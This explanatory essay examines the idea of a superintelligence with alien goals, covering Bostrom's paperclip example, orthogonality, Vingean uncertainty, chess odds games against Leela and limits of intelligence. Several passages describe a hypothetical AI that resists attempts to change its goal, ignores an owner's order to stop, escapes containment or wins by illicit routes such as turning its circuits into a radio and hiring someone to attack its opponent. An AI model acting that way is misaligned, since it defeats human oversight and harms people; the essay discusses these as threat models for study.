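# Superintelligence with Alien Goals: A Mind Smarter Than Ours That Wants What We Do Not

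## A mind that outwits us and wants things foreign to us

A superintelligence with alien goals is a hypothetical mind that thinks far better than any human and pursues goals foreign to human concerns. Novelists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked with versions of the idea since the 1890s. Most now picture an artificial mind, though the idea doesn't require a computer. The standard example is an overwhelmingly capable machine that wants only to make paperclips. It would outwit us in any contest and use what it gained for a purpose that seems pointless to us.

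People already live among creatures whose aims they do not share, and they rely every day on experts and machines that outdo them. Sorting minds by whether they are smarter than humans and whether they share human goals gives four cases. People know how to handle all of them except a mind that is smarter and has different goals.

| | Goals familiar to humans | Goals alien to humans |
|---|---|---|
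| Less intelligent than humans | A child | A wild animal |
| More intelligent than humans | A chess program or a trusted doctor | A superintelligence with alien goals |

A four-year-old is the easy case, because a parent once wanted the same things, such as a biscuit or a later bedtime. She knows what the child wants and can usually see how the child plans to get it.

People can control a wild animal only by outwitting it. A beaver piles mud and sticks against the sound of running water, an urge with no obvious human counterpart. Landowners whose fields it floods run a pipe through the dam and put the intake far out in the pond, where the beaver does not look for the leak. They do not try to understand the urge or argue with the beaver. (A beaver also wants food and living young, as we do, so it is an imperfect example of a mind with foreign goals.) Fences and traps also work because the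 people who set them can think of everything the animal might try.

People dealing with something cleverer than they are rely on knowing what it wants. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5 according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers could not have predicted its exact moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, points out that anyone who could do so could play as well as Deep Blue. But the programmers knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident of the result than of any single move, which is what the entry's title refers to. Similarly, a patient cannot check a surgeon's reasoning, but he knows the surgeon wants him to recover, and if he doubts the reasoning he can ask a second surgeon who wants that too. It also helps that the surgeon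 and the program are each superior in only one field.

Neither containment nor trust carries over to a mind that is smarter than us and has goals foreign to ours. Containment is designed to stop the escapes its builders thought of, and a smarter mind can think of more. Trust takes more than knowing what the other party wants. Kasparov knew that Deep Blue was trying to beat him, and knowing this didn't help him. His defeat was harmless because it was confined to a chess game. The more capable a superintelligence is, the surer we can be that it will achieve its goals, but that is no comfort when nobody chose the outcome for our sake.

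### Superintelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It is an intellect far superior to even the most gifted people in practically every field, and those fields include social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. It would be better than your dentist at dentistry, your lawyer at contracts, and your most tactful friend at breaking bad news. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on, and Bostrom allows for a single computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue.

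He also uses it to rule out Deep Blue, which was smart only about chess and, even at chess, not vastly better than the best humans. He rules out corporations and the scientific community as well. Both manage intellectual feats beyond any individual, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

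The second half of the description depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, such as the pleasure of playing the piano. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps with something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do, but which averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything people care about. He later developed these ideas in a book. Philosophical Disquisitions' blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) criticizes the book for never defining final goals, and defines them as the goals to which an agent tailors everything else it does.

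That description fits an imagined machine better than people. Human drives compete and change with mood and circumstances, and Bostrom concedes that we may have no top goal. He supposes that a superintelligence could have a single, explicit top goal, and much of the later argument depends on that assumption.

An alien goal is a final goal that has no place among human concerns. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating decimal places of pi for ever. Anyone can understand these aims, but they are alien because no person would devote a life to them, let alone a planet's resources. A goal can be alien even when the steps towards it look familiar. For example, a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would use steel and electricity, as a car factory does.

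### From Martians to paperclips

In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells describes Martians whose minds are to ours "as ours are to those of the beasts that perish". They have studied humanity the way a man with a microscope studies the creatures in a drop of water, and their mathematics is far ahead of ours. Their bodies have dwindled to little more than a brain with tentacles. The narrator speculates that such a brain would become a "mere selfish intelligence", without the emotions that a human body brings with it. Humans fail to defeat the Martians, who are eventually killed by earthly bacteria.

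Wells's Martians have superior minds, but their goals are those of human colonists, which any reader can follow. Mars is cooling, its oceans have shrunk until they cover only a third of the surface, and the Martians' only escape is to the warmer Earth. To make the invasion intelligible, the narrator reminds his readers of the bison and the dodo, and of the Tasmanians, whom European settlers wiped out within fifty years, and asks whether humans are merciful enough to complain. He even compares the Martians' habit of injecting themselves with human blood to our own meat-eating as an intelligent rabbit would see it.

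The statistician I. J. Good saw early that a superior machine's aims were separate from its abilities. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and the machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it. Good thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how.

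The better-known statement came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was not pessimistic about this, and he opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

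Good also tried to put a monetary value on an ultraintelligent machine. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that the machine was by definition worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times the value of Keynes. The machine's intelligence accounts for the size of that number, but whether it is positive or negative depends on what the machine is trying to do.

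Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into the intelligence half of the problem while writing fiction. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In his introduction to the story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2002), he recalls that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists first tried the device. So he wrote the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and sold it to the magazine editor John W. Campbell. He planned to write the "important" story, with the human hero, next. When he later tried something like it, Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

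Vinge accepted the lesson. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints a passage in which he advises writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. He adds that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but no dog ever could. The blog Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly, given that he had been printing stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. It also cites the science journalist Ed Yong's work on how other species perceive the world, which people can describe without being able to imagine living in it. Both points are partly right, since a writer can describe what a superior mind brings about, as Wells did. But an author can write about a rocket without designing one that flies, whereas putting a brilliant plan in a story requires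 coming up with one. And people who describe a dog's world are cleverer than the dog, while Campbell's difficulty was how a lesser mind could describe a superior one.

By the 1990s Vinge thought the difficulty extended well beyond fiction. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) credits Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but faults him for not pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He says less about the machine's goals, but one aside runs against the usual fear of unfamiliar motives. Humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and he suggests that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

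Bostrom's 2003 paper combined superintelligence with alien goals. It uses the example of paperclips twice, for different purposes. The first use is in a list of ways in which artificial minds may differ from ours. Bostrom writes that such minds need not have humanlike motives. He first describes a superintelligence whose supreme goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. He thinks it is also "perfectly possible" to have one whose only goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and which would resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. This is a claim about what could exist, and Bostrom doesn't argue for it here. He gave an argument in his 2012 paper, where he named the claim the orthogonality thesis.

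In the example's second appearance, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and builds a superintelligence that turns first the earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom still concluded that we should build a superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because he thought it could help protect humanity from other dangers, particularly advanced nanotechnology.

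### Malice, malfunction and obedience

People easily confuse the being in the thought experiment with three more familiar figures. The first is the malicious machine of films, which hates people or resents its servitude and sets out to hurt them. Hatred is a human motive, and it involves an interest in its target. The paperclip maker's final goal doesn't involve people, so it has no inherent reason to torment or spare them. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, described this contrast under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed the robot rebellion, with its "primate-like resentment" of low status, as science fiction, and saw a more plausible danger in AI using the scarce resources that humans need to survive.

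A malfunctioning machine fails at what it is trying to do. If an autopilot meant to hold altitude flies into a hill, for example, repairing it serves the goal it already had. Bostrom's paperclip maker was a mistake by its engineers, but it does its job extremely well, so their attempt to repair it would work against its goal.

Bostrom treats an obedient machine with a bad order as a separate danger, warning that the creators of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves. The ends would then be human ones, perhaps greed or conquest, and the remedy would be to change the order or the person who gives it. The distinction is less clear when a machine takes an innocent order too literally, since a factory owner's careless request for more paperclips could start the same trouble as an alien goal. The cases differ in how the machine responds when the owner tells it to stop. An obedient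 machine stops because its final goal is to do as he says, while a machine whose final goal is paperclips has no such reason to stop, even if he is the one who first asked for them.

### Coherence and control

Whether this deserves worry depends first on whether such a mind is coherent. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a mind to surpass us in general wisdom and still care only about paperclips. A sceptic will answer that wisdom rules this out by definition, and that a mind able to see through every human error would also see that its own ambition is absurd. If the sceptic is right, the fourth cell of the table is necessarily empty.

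If such a being is coherent, the other question is what that means for controlling it. Coherence alone would not show that anyone will build such a mind, or that building it would be easy. Bostrom notes that even if nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, it does not follow that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects humans, would be easy in practice. But people have so far managed other minds by outthinking them or by sharing their aims, and it is not obvious what a third method would be.

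## What it would mean to be outwitted every time

A person playing a modern chess program can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. People would be in the same position with a superintelligence, except that the contest could be about anything. Chess is a useful example for working out what this involves, and players' recorded results let us estimate how much of an advantage superior skill gives.

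### Predicting the result without the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point about Deep Blue to any better player. To predict every move such a player makes, you would have to play as well as they do. The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach, so it does not cover tic-tac-toe. It also does not rule out predicting some of the moves. A club player will often guess a grandmaster's next move, such as an obvious recapture, but still lose because of the moves he did not guess.

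A reader commenting on the entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper, one step at a time, so the machine is merely faster than people. This method would produce the correct move, and the principle allows for it by excluding mechanical aids. But the person would be running the program very slowly rather than forecasting what it will do, and he would learn the move only when Deep Blue's method arrived at it. He would run out of time long before then, and even if he finished, he might have no idea why the move was good.

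Vingean uncertainty means being surer of the outcome than of the next move, which can look inconsistent because a game consists only of moves. In Arbital's entry on the subject, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an imaginary second program, RandomBlue, to show why a forecast of the moves doesn't contain a forecast of the result.

Suppose that at each turn you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move. You might give 60% to a natural developing move, 35% to a capture, and the last 5% to moves that look like blunders. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using your percentages. On any single turn, your predictions for the two programs are the same, but you should expect very different games. If the apparent blunders get 5% at every turn, RandomBlue has only about a 13% chance (0.95 to the 40th power) of playing forty moves without one. A decent player can therefore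 expect to beat RandomBlue, but shouldn't expect the same 5% to help against Deep Blue.

The 5% means something different for each program. RandomBlue picks its move by lottery, so the 5% is the chance that the lottery picks that move, and a move that looks bad probably is bad. Deep Blue estimates the value of each move and plays the one with the highest estimate, so your 5% is the chance that you have misjudged the position. If Deep Blue plays the odd-looking move, it must have rated that move above every other. You had rated it near the bottom, so the move is probably much stronger than you thought. You should therefore expect to do worse in the game after a surprise from Deep Blue, but better after the same surprise from RandomBlue.

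You can hold both expectations only because you cannot work out where each move leads. Someone who could follow every line of play to its end would know which moves were blunders and would assign zero probability to Deep Blue playing them.

All of this relies on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. If somebody secretly set the program to lose, and it were as good at losing as it had been at winning, it might give away its queen on move ten. An opponent who thought it was trying to win would spend a long time looking for the trap and grow more worried as he failed to find it, even though his position had improved enormously. He could correctly infer from the surprising move that the program had found a better way to reach its goal than he had foreseen, but he would have to know the goal to tell whether that was good or bad for him.

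This is why a good surgeon's unexpected decision can reassure a patient, but one from a superintelligence with unknown goals could not. Yudkowsky does not conclude that people would be helpless. If the results of an agent's past actions can be described briefly, observers can guess that those results were its goal and expect more of them. They may even be surer of its intermediate steps than of its final goal, which becomes important for control.

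### Moves nobody would have considered

Deep Blue's opponent could at least list the program's legal moves. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't list its options because those options go beyond what they can survey in their heads. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* treats superior intelligence as the classic cause, but a program that is worse than people overall can also surprise them by searching where they don't think to look. Most anecdotes about algorithms behaving unexpectedly fit this pattern, so surprise alone is not evidence of a superior mind.

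In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, and they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. The standard example is cooling a house. Someone in the eleventh century could understand the problem and suggest something sensible, such as running cold river water over the surfaces near the rooms. He could not have thought of an air conditioner, and if a visitor from our time had handed him a drawing of one, he would have had no reason to expect it to cool anything. A longer treatment on the online forum LessWrong lists some of what he didn't know, including the relation between pressure and temperature and the fact that electricity can drive a compressor.

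People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as we do. If accumulated knowledge alone can put us so far ahead of them, a mind that was also cleverer could presumably get even further ahead of us, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. But some domains seem well enough understood to set firm limits. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely enough to be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. LessWrong's discussion also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Their absence would be harder to explain if any of them could travel faster than light, so it is weak evidence that no intelligence anywhere has discovered how. People can also sometimes check an answer they could never have found, for example by having a computer verify each step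 of a proof.

An agent's room for unforeseen moves depends on the domain it operates in. Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to find the best ones by searching, and its known rules do not let people easily rule out a particular event. Tic-tac-toe, treated as pure logic, is at the poor end of the range, followed by chess and Go. The human brain, the internet and the real world are at the rich end.

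Arbital ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as a richer domain than abstract Go because the players are physical things. In its example, a program turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent in the face. A companion page on the Alignment Forum lists some less exotic ways to win at chess, such as drugging the opponent, switching the pieces while he looks away, or sabotaging the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. The page gives a probability of at least one in three that people could not cognitively contain a superintelligence, provided the machine can do more than report which mathematical statements are provable. No calculation supports that figure, but the examples support the more modest claim that a game with few rules can still take place in a rich domain.

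### How close to "always"?

No player is certain to win every game. Chess players measure how close someone comes with the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when he does worse. If one player's rating is D points above another's, his expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players have a gap of zero and expect half a point each. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.1, and the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points it is 0.01, and he expects 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player's share shrinks roughly tenfold with each further 400 points, but it never reaches zero.

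A player who wins 99% of the time sounds unbeatable. Yet if his contests are independent of one another and there are no draws, his chance of winning a hundred in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is only about 37%. More often than not, the weaker side gets at least one win. To have a 99% chance of a perfect hundred, he would need a gap of about 1,600 points, at which the weaker player wins one game in ten thousand. (Players so far apart rarely meet, so the formula is an extrapolation there.)

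The assumption of independence is reasonable for chess, where the pieces go back to their starting squares after every game. In other contests, the winner may carry gains into the next round, which makes long winning streaks more likely, or the loser may find a trick that works and use it again, which makes such streaks less likely. If a single contest settles everything, a long streak doesn't matter, and a 99% chance of winning is nearly as good as certainty.

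### Chess with a piece missing

The Elo formula describes games that start level. People would start with an advantage over a newly built superintelligence, since they would own nearly everything and it might have only the computer it ran on. Chess players test how far skill can make up for such a disadvantage by playing odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces.

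Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Its odds-playing versions had completed more than a million online games by December 2025. In the table, "10 min + 5 s" means the human has ten minutes for the game and gains five seconds with each move.

| Human side | Leela starts without | Human's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | 10 min + 5 s at first, then mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
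| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60 min + 30 s | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, by March 2026 | Its queen (Xiong was missing a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang* (2024) announced the first of these matches as a race to six wins. Liang's international rating was 2687, the highest on record for anyone playing a program that started without a knight, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds games from his home. According to the figures in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), all six of Leela's wins came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds per move. In the other four games, Liang won one and drew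 three.

Benjamin's results show the effect of time even more clearly. He is a former US champion who advised IBM for Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, reported that Benjamin lost 62 practice games against Leela, drew 14 and won one, playing with ten minutes plus three seconds a move. In the match he had about seven times as long to think and won by 4.5 points to 3.5, according to Kaufman, whom Blass (2025) quotes in the same forum thread. Leela took between one and two seconds a move.

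Even the best players in the world do badly against Leela in fast games. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, scored half a point in nine games at three minutes plus two seconds. Hikaru Nakamura won his first game at that speed, then drew two and lost 13 of the next 15. That was a good result compared with his peers'. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, notes that players in the world's top fifty had previously scored 4% in 80 games. Kaufman told Restrepo (2025) and other members of the same forum that after an upgrade in January 2025, Leela had lost only two of nearly 1,500 blitz games against all opponents, although it started each game a knight down.

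The Jerusalem event tested a bigger handicap with much more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports on 19 strong players, with prize money to encourage serious play. Leela's opponents at rook odds had an average rating of 2166, and Leela performed like a player rated 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. Most of these opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so the figure may understate Leela's strength.

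The tournament report also describes how Leela recovered from such a bad start. No human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, measured by comparing the player's moves with those of another strong program. Some players lost with accuracies of 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its deficit, until one serious human mistake brought the game close to level and smaller ones decided it. Kaufman estimates that at this speed a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

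*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a 300-dollar prize that Kaufman offered in 2026 to the first titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen, and the human played without a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, which were played with three minutes on the clock and no extra time per move, so Kaufman added one second per move. Strong players then played more than 400 further games, and only Xiong finished ahead. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so even one extra second per move was valuable. In the next challenge, which began on 21 March 2026, Leela gave up both knights and the time limit returned to three minutes with no extra time per move.

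So a superior player can overcome some deficits that would normally be decisive, depending heavily on how long the other side has to think. The deficit it can overcome may also grow as the player improves. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an earlier version of Leela by 7 points to 3 when Leela played without one of its knights. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this network had 14 wins, two draws and two losses in an unofficial match against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes plus ten seconds. By December Leela had beaten Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. The handicap hadn't changed, but the program had become better at playing from behind, so anyone who had used Navara's result to decide how large an advantage was safe would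 have been wrong within nine months.

The results are a poor guide to the odds in a conflict with a superintelligence, because Leela's opponents had advantages that people in the thought experiment would not have. They knew what the program was trying to do and could see all of its pieces, and the program could not bring in more pieces from outside the game.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

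On some tasks, a superintelligence could do little better than people. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly from tasks so hard that no mind could do them well. Tic-tac-toe is easy enough that two people who know the basic strategy will always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either of them unless it did something outside the game.

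Predicting a chaotic system is a task with a low ceiling on performance, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Better computers and thermometers extend this limit only slowly.

A pinball shows how quickly a small error in a prediction can grow. Suppose the ball bounces among round posts of radius R and travels a distance of 2R from each post to the next. If it arrives a small distance *d* to one side of where you expected, it hits a slightly different part of the curved surface. For a nearly head-on hit, this changes its direction afterwards by about 2*d*/R radians. Over the distance to the next post, that adds 4*d* to the original error, making it five times as large. The error grows by the same factor at every bounce. If it starts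 at the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, then after twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is about the size of a post, so you no longer know whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it.

Measuring the starting position more precisely helps very little. Improving the measurement from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a millionfold gain, lets you predict fewer than nine more bounces. Quantum uncertainty eventually stops further improvement, whatever mind is doing the measuring.

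Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate. That is plausible but unproven, as they acknowledge. They also note that a superintelligence could still predict statistics, such as how often the ball ends up in each part of the table. And an agent that can't predict a system may still be able to control it. A pinball player, for example, keeps the ball in play with the flippers without knowing where it will be in twelve bounces.

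A different kind of limit concerns how much faster a more intelligent agent can make discoveries. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as choosing which hypothesis to test next. A fraction *r* of the available hypotheses are productive. An agent of intelligence β picks the best of these with probability β, and otherwise picks at random from the whole pool. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*, and dividing the smarter agent's chance by the other's gives the speed-up:

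M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*]

If every hypothesis is productive, *r* and M are both 1, because even random choices succeed. When half of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with an intelligence level of 0.9 is about 1.7 times as fast as one at 0.1 (0.95 divided by 0.55). When only one in a hundred is productive, it is about 8.3 times as fast. The figure never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations, agents at these levels differed by a factor of 1.8 on the easiest task and 8.9 on a hard one that required physical experiments.

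Luuk's simulations also show how much waiting for results can slow an agent down. Each test took a hundred times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis, and so wasted no tests, had to wait for the tests it needed, and took 902 units of time in the physical setting compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

The ceiling of 9 depends heavily on how Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, a test takes the same time whoever designs it, and a smarter agent is only better at choosing from the available hypotheses. A brilliant experimenter also thinks of quicker tests and learns more from each result, but the model leaves out both. It is also unknown where humans belong on the β scale. When Luuk tries a weaker agent, with β at 0.0009, the ceiling rises to 1,000 and the simulated advantage reaches about 82. The point about waiting is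 stronger. If a superintelligence needed to know how a new material aged, or how a drug affected people over months, it would have to wait for some of the answers unless it could work them out from what was already known. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is much less constrained.

### Intelligence without a single scale

Elo ratings and Luuk's β both represent ability as a single number. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence in general can't be measured this way. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments (whether it also includes judging the goals is a separate dispute). The possible goals and environments are vast in number, and skill with one kind may be a poor guide to skill with others. Any overall score has to weight each of them, and no way of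 choosing the weights is neutral. They write that one reasonable formula might rate a system at 3.56 and another would give a very different answer.

They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make. One of their examples is image-recognition software that labels pictures reliably but misreads one after a change too small for people to see. They cite experiments suggesting that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that are invisible to us. In their view, the program has different strengths and blind spots from ours, and the mistake doesn't prove that it is stupid any more than optical illusions prove that we are.

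If they are right, it makes no sense to speak of a machine with ten times human intelligence, or to draw a curve of intelligence rising over time, without saying which abilities the number covers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence still works because it doesn't add abilities together. A mind that is better than another in every field ranks higher however the fields are weighted. "Smarter in everything" must therefore mean better in each field, which is a much stricter standard than a high total. A machine far ahead of us in mathematics but slightly behind in reading faces would not be smarter in everything. Bostrom requires superiority in *practically* every field, which allows a few exceptions, so what his definition implies depends on which fields those are.

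Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even this will happen. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. That is reasonable, though a machine might use tools to make up for a weakness, as people who are bad at arithmetic use calculators.

It also matters who chooses the contest. If people always chose, they would look for the machine's weakest field, so it would have to beat them in every field to be sure of winning. A machine that could choose for itself might need only one field, provided that success there gave it power over the rest. It might get its way every time if it was good enough at making money and persuading people, even if it couldn't catch a ball or recognise a friend's face.

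## How foreign a goal can be

A superintelligence's goal can be foreign to people in three ways. They may understand the goal but not share it, as a farmer understands that a fox wants to eat his hens. They may know exactly what would count as success but not why anyone would care, as with a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand. Or they may lack the concepts needed to describe the goal.

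These differences affect how people can deal with the agent. The farmer can bait a trap because he knows what the fox wants, and someone could at least offer the sand-counter a better sieve. If people couldn't describe an agent's goal, they wouldn't know what to offer it or what to hide from it.

### Animals and extraterrestrials

A farmer has no reason to give a hungry fox a hen, but he gets hungry too, so he can guess that the fox will look for a gap in the fence and run when the dog barks. Animals mostly want food, safety and living offspring, which people also want. Even a beaver's urge to pile up mud makes sense to anyone who knows that a deep pond keeps predators away from its lodge. People's long experience with animals is therefore not experience with alien goals.

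Bostrom thinks an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably be familiar in the same way if it had evolved. A creature that ignored hunger, injury and its own young would leave few descendants. So it would not be very surprising if extraterrestrials had motives related to food, air, temperature, disease, predators and offspring. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and worry about their reputations. Wells's Martians, who want a warmer planet, fit this description well.

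Minds that share basic motives can still have different tastes. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Such a monster might well want a mate, but presumably one of its own kind. The artist seems to have assumed that any creature would find the woman attractive, when attractiveness depends on the mind of the observer.

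A machine has no such evolutionary history. Engineers can build one that doesn't mind damage, and nothing will eliminate it as long as it does its job. So Bostrom argues that an artificial mind could be much less like us than an extraterrestrial would be, and need not care about food, injury or reputation for their own sake. A machine whose goal was to count the sand on Boracay might still protect itself, but only because it couldn't keep counting if it were wrecked.

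Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand or calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That is plausible if engineers write the goal down, because a few lines of code can define the digits of pi and nobody has managed the same for kindness. Goals that a machine acquires in training could also be very foreign. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that the usual training method, which adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little to improve its performance, most easily produces preferences that are complex, weird and unintended.

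The contrast between extraterrestrials and machines is less firm than it looks. All known animals come from Earth and share distant ancestors, so they are weak evidence about life elsewhere. Bostrom claims only that a machine *need not* share human motives, and he mentions that one copied in detail from a human brain might inherit them.

### Goals that seem to have no point

People have calculated trillions of digits of pi, partly to test their computers and partly to break records. But they would be baffled by a mind that wanted the digits for their own sake and wanted nothing else.

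In a dialogue by Yudkowsky and Soares, a species of intelligent birds has evolved to feel that a nest is "correct" when it contains a prime number of stones, such as thirteen but not nine. One bird is sure that aliens would eventually realise how much they were missing by living in incorrect nests. Another replies that the aliens would not be disagreeing with the birds about thirteen, because they would never consider the question. She compares this to humour. An alien could learn to predict which jokes make the birds laugh without finding any of them funny, and it would not be making a mistake.

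Because the birds evolved, they also show how much the goals of extraterrestrials could vary under Bostrom's argument. Evolved creatures may have the usual interest in food and offspring and also a passion that comes from an accident in their history. The second bird expects to find love and friendship in quite a few evolved species, but not a sense of humour or an interest in correct nests. She is less hopeful about finding even love or friendship in a machine.

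A creature like this may seem to have a compulsion or to be making a mistake, rather than to have a strange goal. Asking what would make it stop helps to tell these apart. If learning more facts would end the behaviour, it rested on an error. If the creature would gladly be rid of the urge, compulsion is the better word. *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (Yao, 2019) describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes her hands seven times before leaving home, and who need not see anything good in doing so. An agent with a final goal keeps it after learning new facts, makes plans to achieve it, and would not choose to lose it.

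Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), an earlier version of the bird story, shows how a species can be wrong about what its goal requires without the goal itself being a mistake. Its creatures live to build correct heaps of pebbles but can't say what makes a heap correct. One leader declared that 91 was correct, and his followers built heaps of that size for centuries before the best-educated people came to doubt it. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19 (19 × 103 = 1,957).

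The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Ninety-one is 7 times 13, and 1,957 is 19 times 103, so the leader had made a real mistake, which better arithmetic corrected. But learning arithmetic makes the pebble-sorters better at building prime heaps without reducing their interest in them, and they have no wish to lose that interest. By both tests they have a goal. One reader commented that he hadn't noticed the heaps were primes until someone pointed it out. Once he knew, he could have sorted pebbles to their complete satisfaction, but he would have been no closer to seeing why it mattered.

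### The man who wants a saucer of mud

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe thought there were limits to what a person could intelligibly want. In her book *Intention* (1957), she imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. As Yao explains, Anscombe thinks we must either discover what he finds desirable about the mud or conclude that he is "a babbling loon". His wish would make sense if, for instance, he wanted the mud for a shabby-chic centrepiece.

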